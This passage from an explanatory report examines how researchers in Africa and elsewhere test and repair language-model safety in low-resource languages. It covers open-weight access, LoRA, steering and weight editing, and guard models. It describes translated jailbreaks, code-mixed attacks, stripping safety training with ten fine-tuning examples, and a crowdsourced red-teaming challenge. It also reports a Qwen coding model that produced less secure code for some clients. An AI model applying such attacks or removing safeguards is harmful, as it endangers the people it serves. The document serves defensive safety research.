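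OpenAI's cut-off dates create a similar divide without anyone making a choice. A laboratory that was already fine-tuning in 2025 could continue until January 2027 if it stayed active, while one founded in Kano in June 2026 could not start. The rule favours places where the field is older, even though location is not a criterion. A new laboratory could get round it if it knew an established one that still had access and was willing to run the jobs.

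## Open-weight models and what their suppliers still control

The researcher in Kano could avoid most of these problems by downloading an open-weight model. She would not need an account with the developer or have to pay per token. There would be no filter around the model, so any refusal would come from the model itself. She could record its activations as it processed a Hausa request, retrain it and, if the licence allowed, publish the repaired version. If reviewers asked for 500 more prompts two years later, she could run them on the same copy.

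No company or government could switch off a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026) draws this lesson from the suspension of Fable 5, and gives the example of a model that runs on a health worker's phone without a foreign server. Vota accepts that base models, chips and security patches still come from abroad. In his view, the risk changes from suddenly losing a tool that people rely on to missing the next upgrade, which they can plan for. Safety researchers have more reason than most users to worry about missing upgrades, because their findings matter less once people move to newer models.

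### What the supplier decides

Alibaba changed its policy on its largest models twice in a year. In September 2025 it released Qwen3-Max only through its API, and it did the same with its next leading models, according to AI Central. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, but the downloadable version cannot read images and lacks the hosted version's context window of 1 million tokens. A researcher using the downloadable version could not test whether a photograph of a request written in Hausa gets past the model's refusals, although users of the hosted version could send one.

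The supplier also chooses the size. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. Compressed to four bits (half a byte) each, they take up:

2.4 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,200 gigabytes

A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so even a well-equipped university laboratory could not load Alibaba's best model on one machine. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, needs about 14 gigabytes at the same compression. To study the larger model, a laboratory in Kano would have to rent several servers. Otherwise, it can study only a smaller model, if Alibaba releases one.

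Open-weight releases seldom include the training data. Meta released its newest open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, without its data or training code (Saini, 2026, *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*), so the researcher in Kano still could not check whether its safety training had included any Hausa. The American research institute Ai2 is an exception, as it publishes the source code for its OLMo model and information about the training data.

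### Licences and gated downloads

The main licences of 2026 place few limits on universities. The table includes DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, as an example of that company's terms.

| Model | Licence | Limits by region, use or user |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Max | Custom | Attribution above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue; separate licence for model-hosting and coding-assistant businesses above $50 million a year |
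| DeepSeek, R1 | MIT | None |
| Google, Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Meta, Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | None |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are open-source licences that let anyone use, change, sell and pass on the material as long as they keep the legal notices. The rights under Apache 2.0 are irrevocable, so Alibaba cannot withdraw them for Qwen3.8-27B, though it can set stricter terms for its next model. It already varies its terms from model to model. In the Hugging Face thread *Why isn't it Apache 2.0 licensed?*, a user of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next complains that the model has a custom licence.

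Older licences caused more problems for red-teaming. Meta's Llama terms and Google's terms for earlier Gemma models banned a list of harmful uses, which left it unclear whether a researcher was allowed to deliberately make the model produce a fraud message. The best-known regional exclusion was in Meta's terms for the image-reading Llama 3.2 models and all of Llama 4, which gave no rights to people or companies based in the European Union. Researchers in Nairobi could still use these models.

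Unequal treatment is more likely when a download is gated, because the publisher can refuse requests. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, publishers can approve requests automatically or review each one, and can ask for details such as the applicant's country and employer. A publisher who reviews requests by hand could turn down every applicant from Nigeria without announcing a rule. There is no well-documented case of a publisher refusing a safety researcher because of her country. A single refusal would be weak evidence of such discrimination, since publishers need not give a reason.

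Access gates are also easy to bypass when the licence allows copying. Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed versions of other developers' models, is the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, according to Constellation Research. Someone whom Meta refused access could often download such a copy instead.

Researchers commonly depend on Hugging Face to download open-weight models. Nvidia, whose chips run most of these models, agreed in September 2026 to buy the site and promised to keep it open. The sale does not affect copies that people have already downloaded. If Nvidia or the US government later restricted the site, researchers could still get some models elsewhere. Alibaba, for instance, also published Qwen3.8-27B on ModelScope, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026).

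### The shift to Chinese models

Constellation Research reports that in August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 models built on Qwen and 82,506 built on Google's models. Developers were adding about 200 Qwen versions a day. Alibaba reports more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, while Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). These figures are a poor guide to what researchers in the Global South use, because they are worldwide and some of the derivatives are only compressed copies.

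The evidence from Africa is mostly about businesses. allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026) describes Curacel, a Nigerian insurance platform that uses the Chinese model GLM for routine work and Western models for complex or sensitive tasks. On research, Okolo wrote in Lawfare in January that Africans were increasingly using models such as DeepSeek because the United States had neglected local research capacity. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026), Munga argues that developers choose Chinese models for practical reasons and would switch if American companies offered something better.

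Sunflower is the best-documented case. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit that works with the government, released two Sunflower models in October 2025, both retrained from Qwen 3. allAfrica reports that the developers had also tried tools from Meta and Google, but that Qwen handled Ugandan languages better. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team collected text that was not on the web by scanning out-of-print books and transcribing radio programmes. The larger model translated more accurately than its rivals in 24 of 31 Ugandan languages. When the team asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport, Sunflower explained the procedure, while ChatGPT misinterpreted the request as a question about kilometres.

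Akera and colleagues also argue that people who live in the region and speak its languages can judge a model's failures faster and with more nuance than a distant team that relies on contractors. The same is true of safety testing, where only someone who understands the local context may recognize that a reply is dangerous.

Sunbird turned to Gemma, Google's open-weight family, for newer work. Munga explains that Gemma's smaller models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3, need less computing power to run, fit on phones and can handle speech, which helps people who cannot read. allAfrica instead attributes the move to Sunflower's earlier answers, which had favoured Beijing and avoided sensitive questions. Both reasons may have played a part. Sunbird's Hugging Face page lists versions of Sunflower built on both Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, so it has not abandoned Qwen.

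Sunbird could change suppliers because it owned its text collection and tests and could use both with another model. In The Standard's *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models*, Lawrence Nderu, a computing researcher at Jomo Kenyatta University, recommends that African institutions plan for such a change by using Chinese models as "scaffolding" while they train researchers and build their own datasets and language benchmarks.

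### Political controls in Chinese models

Since 2023, Chinese rules have forbidden generative AI services from producing content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Developers train their models to comply, and the effects remain in the downloaded weights. When CBS News asked Qwen whether China had forced labour camps for Uyghurs, the model answered that there were none (*Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*).

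These habits can survive retraining in another language. The China Media Project, a research group, asked Sunflower political questions in Luganda, three times each. Its answers on Taiwanese history were balanced, but it described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics, avoided criticizing the country's human rights record and denied that Xi Jinping is a dictator.

The China Media Project also asked Sunflower why Ugandan members of parliament are paid so much, and it replied that they work hard and that high pay attracts talent. Qwen readily describes their pay as controversial, so the flattering answer probably came from the Ugandan retraining or the text used for it. A model adapted locally can have political biases that did not come from its foreign supplier.

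Sources disagree about how easily developers can remove the Chinese controls. Interpretic AI, a company that publishes modified models, put 113 politically sensitive questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. It judged that the original model censored 98 answers and a version with edited weights censored 4, according to *中國開放權重模型 Qwen 的審查與程式碼差距量測* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. Nous Research, an American laboratory, retrained the same model and reported that the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%. It called the bias "shallow" (Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*). However, Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* cites a later China Media Project report which found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the embedded guidance.

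Both companies have an interest in showing that their modified models work. Interpretic did not publish its method or say which model judged the answers, and by 1 November the anoni.net community had found no independent replication. The results may also differ because refusals are easier to count and remove than slanted answers. Interpretic warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong.

The controls can distort safety research on other subjects. A team in Nairobi, for example, might retrain a small Qwen model as a filter for harmful requests. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports that one such filter, from the American company Perplexity, scored requests about China 16 points higher than similar requests about other places on a 100-point scale of how much they warranted restriction. The Nairobi team's filter might block questions about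 the Chinese loans that paid for Kenya's railway, and testers could mistake those blocks for caution. Leybovich works for Hirundo, which publishes patches for such models. Its patches reduced the bias by 46% to 82% but did not always remove it.

Hirundo also claims that the controls affect computer code. It asked a Qwen coding model to write the same web application for different clients. Its testers could break into 70% of the applications written for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because Hirundo tested one model and chose the task with the clearest gap from 11 tasks. It could not tell whether the difference was deliberate.

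#### Does this replace one dependence with another?

A team that switches to an open-weight model still depends in part on foreign suppliers. If it moves from GPT to Qwen, it relies on Alibaba for the next version and inherits political controls it did not choose. allAfrica adds that running a model in-house shifts the dependence to suppliers of chips and cloud services. The same is true of a downloaded American model.

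But switching from an API to downloaded weights matters more than switching countries. A team with Qwen's weights can measure its political controls, try to remove them and publish the result without Alibaba's permission. A team that uses Qwen through Alibaba's API has the same difficulty the researcher in Kano had with an American model. SpeechMap, a public project that tests what models will discuss, received many error messages from the hosted Qwen-Max and concluded that the service used a separate filter. Researchers can also download the American models Gemma and Muse Glimmer, so they can compare suppliers or leave one whose terms get worse.

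### Whether findings carry over to closed models

In 2025, CSIS's *An Open Door* cited a lag of about 15 months between open and closed models. Epoch AI estimated a lag of four months in 2026, but only for the leading models of each kind. Most laboratories in the Global South can run only much smaller models, which are further behind.

Models with similar abilities may fail in different ways because their developers trained them on different data and used different methods to teach them to refuse. Aziz and colleagues found that three open-weight models often represented a Swahili request as harmful but answered it anyway. The pattern is more likely to be common because it appeared in all three, but this does not show that GPT-5.6 Luna works the same way. In Azime and colleagues' test, Luna handled risk in African languages far better than the small Llama model.

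The researcher in Kano can still use an open model to work out what to look for in a closed one. If the signal of harm is present but weaker in Hausa, a model should refuse blatant requests in Hausa but answer milder ones that it would refuse in English. She could write requests that range from mild to blatant, translate them, and find how blatant a request must be in each language before the closed model refuses it. A higher threshold in Hausa would fit the explanation but not prove it, since a filter that handles Hausa poorly could produce the same result.

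Open-weight models are also worth studying for their own sake. Farmers in Uganda rely on Sunflower for weather forecasts and crop advice, so a study that finds unsafe answers in it is useful whether or not ChatGPT has the same fault.

### The dispute over releasing weights

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, accepts this in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He cites an experiment in which training a model on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid its safety training. But he argues that restricting open weights may still make the world less safe.

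He argues that because most countries cannot train leading models, downloads are one of their few routes to AI that they control. If governments close that route and offer no supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation, where regulators could see less of what they do. He adds that restricting downloads would not have prevented the $0.20 experiment, which used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

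His evidence that people evade restrictions is indirect, because neither of his examples concerns limits on model weights. He cites smugglers who shipped at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. The suspension of Fable 5 is a closer parallel. Lingua Sinica reports that Jürgen Seitz, a German professor, responded by urging Europe to adopt Chinese open-weight models for the time being, though one opinion piece does not show that many users switched.

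The point about closed models has weakened since the experiment, because providers now check fine-tuning jobs and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. But nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, and the danger grows as models become more capable. Anyone can run GLM-5.2 without content moderation, and researchers cited by Lingua Sinica consider it good enough for offensive hacking, although less capable than Anthropic's restricted Mythos.

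Gomes proposes controls built into chips, including signed records of every training run above a set size. But he also says that removing safeguards takes almost no computing power, so a run with ten examples would fall far below any such threshold. The records would help governments notice someone training a powerful new model, but not someone removing the safeguards from a downloaded one.

The effect of a restriction on safety research depends largely on which models it covers. A ban on releasing models as large as Qwen3.8-Max would barely affect the researcher in Kano, because she cannot run them, and it would cover the models most useful to an attacker. A ban that also covered models of 8 or 27 billion parameters would leave her with only APIs, and she could no longer look for the cause of the Hausa failures or repair them herself.

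## Making a downloaded model safer with little hardware

The researcher in Kano now has an 8-billion-parameter model on her own disk, and it answers harmful requests in Hausa that it refuses in English. She can retrain it, alter its computation while it runs, or screen requests before they reach it. The hardware she needs depends mainly on how much of the model she retrains.

### Training on requests and refusals

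To retrain the model herself, the researcher uses the same kind of examples as in a provider's fine-tuning service, each pairing a harmful request *x* with a good refusal *y*. Training changes the weights so that the model gives the refusal a higher probability, token by token. It does this by reducing a number called the loss:

loss = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + …]

Here *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) is the probability the model assigns to the second token of the refusal, given the request and the first token. Engineers call this training method supervised fine-tuning.

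Many developers then add direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also uses a bad reply to each request. Write *p*₀ for the model's probabilities before this stage and *p* for its current ones. For a good reply *g* and a bad reply *b*, DPO increases the margin

*m* = log [*p*(*g*) / *p*₀(*g*)] − log [*p*(*b*) / *p*₀(*b*)]

The margin can grow even if both replies become less likely. If the probability of the good refusal halves and that of the bad answer falls to a hundredth of what it was, *m* is log 0.5 − log 0.01, or about 3.9, which counts as success in training. But the model is now more likely to write something else, which may be nonsense.

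### How LoRA saves memory

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common set-up uses 16 bytes for every parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (how the loss changes with that weight), 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that steady the training. For the model in Kano, that comes to:

8 billion × 16 bytes = 128 gigabytes

Even an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, has at most 80 gigabytes.

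Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from 2021, avoids most of this. A language model consists largely of matrices, grids of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. LoRA keeps each matrix *W* fixed and trains a correction, which is the product of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*. For an input *u*, the output becomes:

*Wu* + *BAu*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank *r* of 16, *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain:

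2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers

That is 0.8% of the original. But a product of thin matrices can express only fairly simple changes. This may be enough to teach a model to refuse, but probably not to teach it a language it handles poorly.

If the model has 32 layers and the researcher adapts four such matrices in each, she trains 16.8 million numbers in total, which take up 0.27 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. The fixed weights need no gradients or averages, so she can also compress them.

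| Task, for 8 billion parameters | Fixed weights | Trained numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | None | 128 GB | 128 GB |
| LoRA, fixed weights at 16 bits | 16 GB | 0.27 GB | 16.3 GB |
| LoRA, fixed weights at 4 bits | 4 GB | 0.27 GB | 4.3 GB |
| Running the model at 4 bits | 4 GB | None | 4 GB |

The model also needs a few gigabytes of working memory, and more for long texts, but 4-bit LoRA still fits on a gaming graphics card with 12 or 16 gigabytes. The finished correction is a file of about 34 megabytes, which she can send over a slow connection to anyone who has the same base model.

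### An attempt in Hausa

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, applied these methods to Hausa. Most of the team work at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon or at Bayero University in Kano. They translated 10,000 examples from an English safety dataset with Google Translate. People then corrected 3,000 of them, restoring harmful wording that the translation had softened and replacing Western settings with local ones.

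The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA on two 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs. They used Google's Gemini to judge the model's replies to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in Hausa. The table shows helpfulness and language quality as scores out of 100.

| Version | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% | 25.6 | 2.1 |
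| Supervised, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| Supervised, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| Supervised then DPO, 3,000 examples | 11.0% | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| Supervised then DPO, 10,000 examples | 11.0% | 23.5 | 3.6 |

Every version, including the original, scored 100% for safety on the harmful prompts. The original model scored this high because its Hausa was too poor to give useful help. For example, when a prompt asked how to steal candles from a shop, it gave a rambling answer about the shop.

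Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to refuse in much better Hausa, but also made it refuse many harmless requests. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples reduced both problems. DPO reduced the false refusals, but the language quality fell almost to where it had started. Lemofouet and colleagues explain that DPO rewards the model for preferring one reply over another, not for writing fluently.

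Even the better scores are doubtful. One prompt asked what *dahu* is. It is a Hausa food made from millet, but the model trained on 10,000 examples described an animal-welfare organisation. Gemini, the judge, rated that answer helpful and its language high quality. It was evidently scoring fluency over accuracy, and no panel of native speakers checked its scores.

Two A100s were enough for the training, so hardware does not explain the poor results. The model knew little Hausa to begin with, and the training examples were translations. Better examples are scarce. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found that all the safety data on longer conversations in Hausa and Swahili came from a single synthetic pipeline, and found no dataset in Ajami, the Arabic-based script that some people use to write Hausa. Filling these gaps depends more on paying Hausa writers than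 on getting more chips.

### Steering and editing

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations while the model runs. If *h* is the activation at some layer and *v* is a direction associated with harmful prompts, the program replaces *h* with:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength. A value that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large can make the model refuse harmless requests or write gibberish. Aziz and colleagues based their repair on this, strengthening the harm signal only in prompts that already scored as harmful.

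Steering needs little computing power because finding *v* only requires running the model on example prompts and averaging the activations. If the layer is 4,096 numbers wide, *v* is 4,096 numbers long. But steering can only strengthen a signal that is already in the model. If nothing in the activations marks a Hausa request as harmful, the researcher has to retrain the model or switch to another. Steering also protects only people who run her modified program.

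*Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025), from a team mostly at the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, makes a model safer by editing its weights instead. The method first finds the attention heads that matter most in a given language. An attention head is a part of a layer that selects which earlier words to use. The team gave the model simple tasks in each language, such as naming a country's capital, with a few worked examples, and recorded each head's average output. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which confused the model, and restored one head's recorded output at a time. They chose to edit the heads that did most to bring back the right answer.

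To find out what to change in those heads, the team fine-tuned a second copy of the model to give harmful answers. Subtracting the original weights *M* from the harmful copy's weights gives a difference *H*. The team set *H* to zero outside the chosen heads and moved the original model the opposite way:

new weights = *M* − *λH*

The method changes about 3% of a model's parameters. The team tested it on versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi with up to 8 billion parameters, in 12 languages including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. They report far fewer harmful answers, both in languages with plenty of text and in those with little. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the team excluded any it declined to judge, so the results may leave out some of the worst.

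The 3% figure understates the resources the method needs. Someone first has to train the harmful copy, which requires enough memory for training, and then keep a deliberately dangerous model secure.

*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) combines this work with three related studies into a programme for researchers with little computing power.

| Study | Languages or cultures | Finding | Remedy and result |
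|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 12 languages | More harmful answers in low-resource languages | Editing selected heads; fewer harmful answers |
| Cultural harm | 11 cultures | Replies pass toxicity tests but local annotators call them insensitive or harmful | Fine-tuning on local people's preferences; far fewer such replies |
| Mixed languages, such as Hindi and English | Several, including Hindi and Arabic | Attacks succeed about 69% of the time, against 9% in English | Redirecting attention to words such as "violence"; recovers about 80% of the lost safety |
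| Factual corrections | 8 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Kannada | Corrections made in English often fail to carry over | Merging models; narrows the gap without closing it |

The result for mixed languages matters a great deal in cities where people switch languages within a sentence. Recovering 80% of the lost safety would cut the attack success rate from 69% to about 21%, still more than twice the rate in English.

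The review also misdescribes the *Soteria* team's own test set as having 3,150 prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, and reports that the method improved safety in all ten. According to the *Soteria* paper, those figures belong to an older test set, MultiJail. The team's own set has 3,000 prompts in 12 languages, none of them African, so whether the method works in Swahili or Hausa remains open.

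A researcher may not need to train a model if someone has already trained the right ones. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) start with one model fine-tuned for safety in English and another fine-tuned for a low-resource language. They replace some of the language-tuned model's layers with those of the safety model, or blend the two. The combined model gave fewer harmful answers on MultiJail and did about as well as the language-tuned model on general tests.

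### Small guard models

The researcher could also run her own filter, called a guard model. Azime and colleagues used their *AfriGuard* data to train one with only 270 million parameters. Full training at 16 bytes per parameter takes 4.3 gigabytes, not counting working memory, about the same as 4-bit LoRA on the larger model.

Azime and colleagues found that in ten African languages it was competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, a Google guard model more than 30 times its size. They also trained a small model to recognise refusals, which a researcher could use instead of paying for a large model to judge every reply. Its F1 score, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was over 90 in both English and African languages. An existing multilingual detector scored under 70.

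The guard model would suit a clinic in Kano that runs its own chatbot, because the clinic controls what reaches the main model. Although the guard model runs on a laptop, its development had foreign support. Google's charitable arm helped fund the dataset and training, and a grant from Cohere's research arm gave the team access to some of the models it used.

### The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge

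To check any of these repairs, the researcher needs attacks written in the languages people use. In March 2026, Zindi and the GSMA, the trade body for mobile phone operators, launched a competition to collect them. According to Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026), anyone could enter, alone or in a team of up to four, for a share of $5,000. Each attack had to include a prompt in the original language and in English, the model's reply, and labels for the type of risk and the technique. The rules barred paid services and free trials that require a credit card, so entrants without a card were not at a disadvantage.

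Competitors attacked open-weight models on Hugging Face that developers had built or adapted for African languages. The Zindi list included Pawa-Gemma-Swahili-2B for Swahili, N-ATLaS for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, and InkubaLM, a 0.4-billion-parameter model from the South African company Lelapa AI, for Zulu and Afrikaans. It also included a version of Llama for Amharic and three other languages of the Horn of Africa.

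*Final Scores Are Live* (meganomaly, 2026) reports that 320 people submitted 42,329 attacks in a month, of which the organisers kept 4,216. They removed duplicates, had several language models judge the rest, and discarded any attack that did not reliably produce harmful behaviour when they tried it again. They counted broken replies as neither failures nor refusals, which avoids the flaw in the Hausa safety scores. But the judges were foreign models: Cohere's Aya Expanse, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and, to settle disagreements, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet.

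The largest categories in the final benchmark were harmful instructions (14.5%) and illegal activity (13.0%), followed by misinformation, cybersecurity and unsafe medical advice, according to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. Attackers most often used role play, indirect requests and hypothetical scenarios, all familiar from attacks in English. These percentages depend on what people chose to try, so they don't show how often the models fail.

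Coverage is also uneven. Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo make up 78% of the tests, and Zindi's list offered only two models for those four languages. Ten of the 18 languages share about 5%. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* points out that the organisers published no results for individual models.

A researcher could fill that gap for closed models fairly cheaply. At the prices in the earlier example, with 500 tokens in each prompt and 500 in each reply, running all 4,216 prompts once would cost about $50, or $150 if the language takes three times as many tokens. Judging the replies would cost extra.

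#### Why compressed weights mattered

One competitor needed no cloud computing. In *Probing the Safety Frontier of African-Language LLMs*, Yehoshua (2026) ran copies of N-ATLaS and Pawa-Gemma that others had compressed and published. N-ATLaS, with roughly 7 billion parameters at 4 bits per parameter, takes up about 3.5 gigabytes, and Pawa-Gemma, with 2 billion at 8 bits, takes up about 2 gigabytes. Both fit in an ordinary laptop's memory. Well-known jailbreaks translated into African languages worked on both models.

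Compression also makes the results harder to interpret. Yehoshua warns that compressed models may behave slightly differently from the originals, so someone should repeat a successful attack on the full weights before blaming the developer. The write-up covers only 15 attacks, all successful, so it gives no failure rate.

A laptop is enough for this kind of work because each attack needs only a few replies. If it generates five tokens a second, three 500-token replies take five minutes, but the 10,000 replies in the earlier example would take more than 11 days.

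### Who has the hardware

The Zindi figures Chege cites, in which only 5% of data scientists had their own GPUs or paid for them in the cloud, come from Tsado and Lee (2024), *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, a guest post published on the United Nations Development Programme's website on 12 November 2024. Alexander Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which promotes AI in Africa, and Celina Lee founded Zindi. They analysed usage data for 11,000 data scientists on Zindi but did not say what period the data covered.

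Some of the other 95% use Google Colab, where free sessions have typically included a 16-gigabyte chip. That can handle 4-bit LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model, but the session may end before training finishes, so the 95% is better read as the share without dependable access.

Tsado and Lee equate the $1,000 a month that most of the paying group could afford with roughly two hours a day on an A100. That implies a surprisingly high price:

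$1,000 ÷ (2 × 30 hours) = $16.67 an hour

Later in the post, they say start-ups would spend $5,000 a month for five hours a day on the same chip, or $33.33 an hour. They give no source for either price. The higher price would make sense for a server with eight A100s, which some cloud companies rent only as a unit, but the post refers to a single GPU. The usage data can support the shares of people with each kind of access, but the hours per day were converted at an unexplained price rather than measured.

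More recent prices are lower, even for a faster chip. In May 2026, renting an H100 cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa, compared with a global average of $7.32, according to figures from the GPU price tracker Signwl, reported by allAfrica. A budget of $1,000 a month buys 74 hours at the African price or 137 at the global average. Sarah Rees, who runs Signwl, attributes the difference to limited supply and expensive energy.

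Renting servers abroad could avoid some of the extra cost but has its own drawbacks. In *Locked Out by Design*, written for Lelapa AI, Shikwambane (2025) writes that African start-ups rent overseas servers at inflated prices, use them over slow connections, and work while people in Silicon Valley sleep. Tsado and Lee likewise report that African users often wait until demand elsewhere falls. All three want funders to pay for computing in Africa, so they have a reason to stress the problems, but their accounts agree.

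#### The price of an A100 in Kenya

Another widely repeated figure is probably wrong as people quote it. In her Brookings essay, Chege reports that an A100 GPU cost 75% of GDP per person in Kenya, 69% in Senegal and 22% in South Africa. GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* repeats the Kenyan and Senegalese figures for "a GPU" without naming the model. In her notes, Chege traces the figures to a 2024 report on computing from AI4D, a programme that funds AI research in Africa, and the consultancy Genesis Analytics. The executive summary of the series that includes this report, AI4D's *AI in Africa* (2024), came out in March 2024.

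An A100 cost around $10,000 or more, about five times Kenya's GDP per person of roughly $2,000. The quoted figure of 75% of GDP per person would be about $1,500, so it may refer to a cheaper chip or to renting an A100 for some period. If so, buying an A100 is a much heavier burden than the figure suggests. American export rules do not stop a Kenyan or Nigerian university from buying the chip, so the price is the main obstacle.

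The buyer also needs reliable power. According to figures Chege cites, only 51.5% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022, and countries there average 87 blackouts a year, compared with about one in North America. A laboratory can limit the damage by buying batteries and saving its training progress every few minutes. Training on a rented server would continue through a blackout at the laboratory.

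The University of Cape Town's *Research & Innovation Focus* describes an African Compute Initiative that is expanding access to GPUs for safety research and other uses. Tsado and Miller (2025) warn that without affordable GPUs, reliable power and suitable datasets, new data centres in Africa could sit empty.

### What remains out of reach

A laboratory with $1,000 a month can fine-tune a small model, but it will struggle to tell whether its results are due to chance. Training involves random choices, so a careful study repeats each run. Suppose the researcher in Kano compares four methods on three models, with five runs of each combination. If each of the 60 runs takes ten hours on two H100s, she needs 1,200 GPU-hours. That costs about $8,800 at the global average price or $16,300 at the African one, which is 9 to 16 months of her budget.

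Even better-funded teams skip some of this work. Azime and colleagues did not systematically test different training settings or random seeds. Lemofouet and colleagues studied one model and advise caution about small differences between its versions.

A small budget covers only simple experiments on the largest models. Running Qwen3.8-Max requires at least 16 H100s, even at 4-bit precision. Renting them costs $117 an hour at the global average price, so $1,000 would last eight and a half hours. In that time, the researcher could record the model's activations on a few hundred Hausa prompts. Fine-tuning the model, or using gradients to search for attacks, would take more memory and many more hours.

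The most expensive question is whether a model would be safer in Hausa if its developer had included more Hausa from the start. Answering it means training at least two models from scratch on different mixtures of text. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six operations per parameter per token. For 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, which is modest by current standards, that comes to:

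6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²² operations

The comparison requires two such models. An H100 performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 33,000 hours to train each one. At the global average price, each model would cost about $244,000, or 20 years of a $1,000 monthly budget.

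## What goes untested, and how far access explains it

Testing whether a model is safe in Hausa or Somali costs far less than training one, and several teams published such tests in 2026. These teams found that safety training often carries over poorly from English, especially in small and older models.

### Refusals in different languages

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model Alibaba released in 2024, complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Most Bashkir speakers live in Russia, so the problem is not confined to poor countries. It probably has more to do with how much text and safety data developers have in each language.

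*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares how models respond to harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101 refused many of the prompts in English but none in Yoruba. GPT-4o Mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood the prompts and resisted most attacks in all three languages, so a model can be both competent and safe in Yoruba.

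Refusals were also a weaker sign of safety in Yoruba. The correlation between how often models refused and how often attacks succeeded was −0.84 in English but only −0.41 in Yoruba, because some models, like the one Lemofouet and colleagues tested in Hausa, did little harm only by failing to understand the request. Improving such a model's Yoruba without adding safety training could make it more dangerous.

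Translated tests can also miss attacks that rely on local customs. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, includes harmful requests with a cultural pretext. Models refused most of these in English but complied much more often in Igbo and Igala, two Nigerian languages. Writing such requests requires knowledge of the customs, which API access does not provide.

Most of these models are now old, and the newest closed models may do much better, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in the *AfriGuard* tests. But a clinic or start-up with little money can afford to run only small or older models.

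Most African languages have few resources for AI safety testing. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) says that every African language outside FLORES-200, a translation test set covering about 200 languages worldwide, needs "foundational support". Africa has roughly 2,000 languages, so the great majority of them fall into this group.

### What standard evaluations assume

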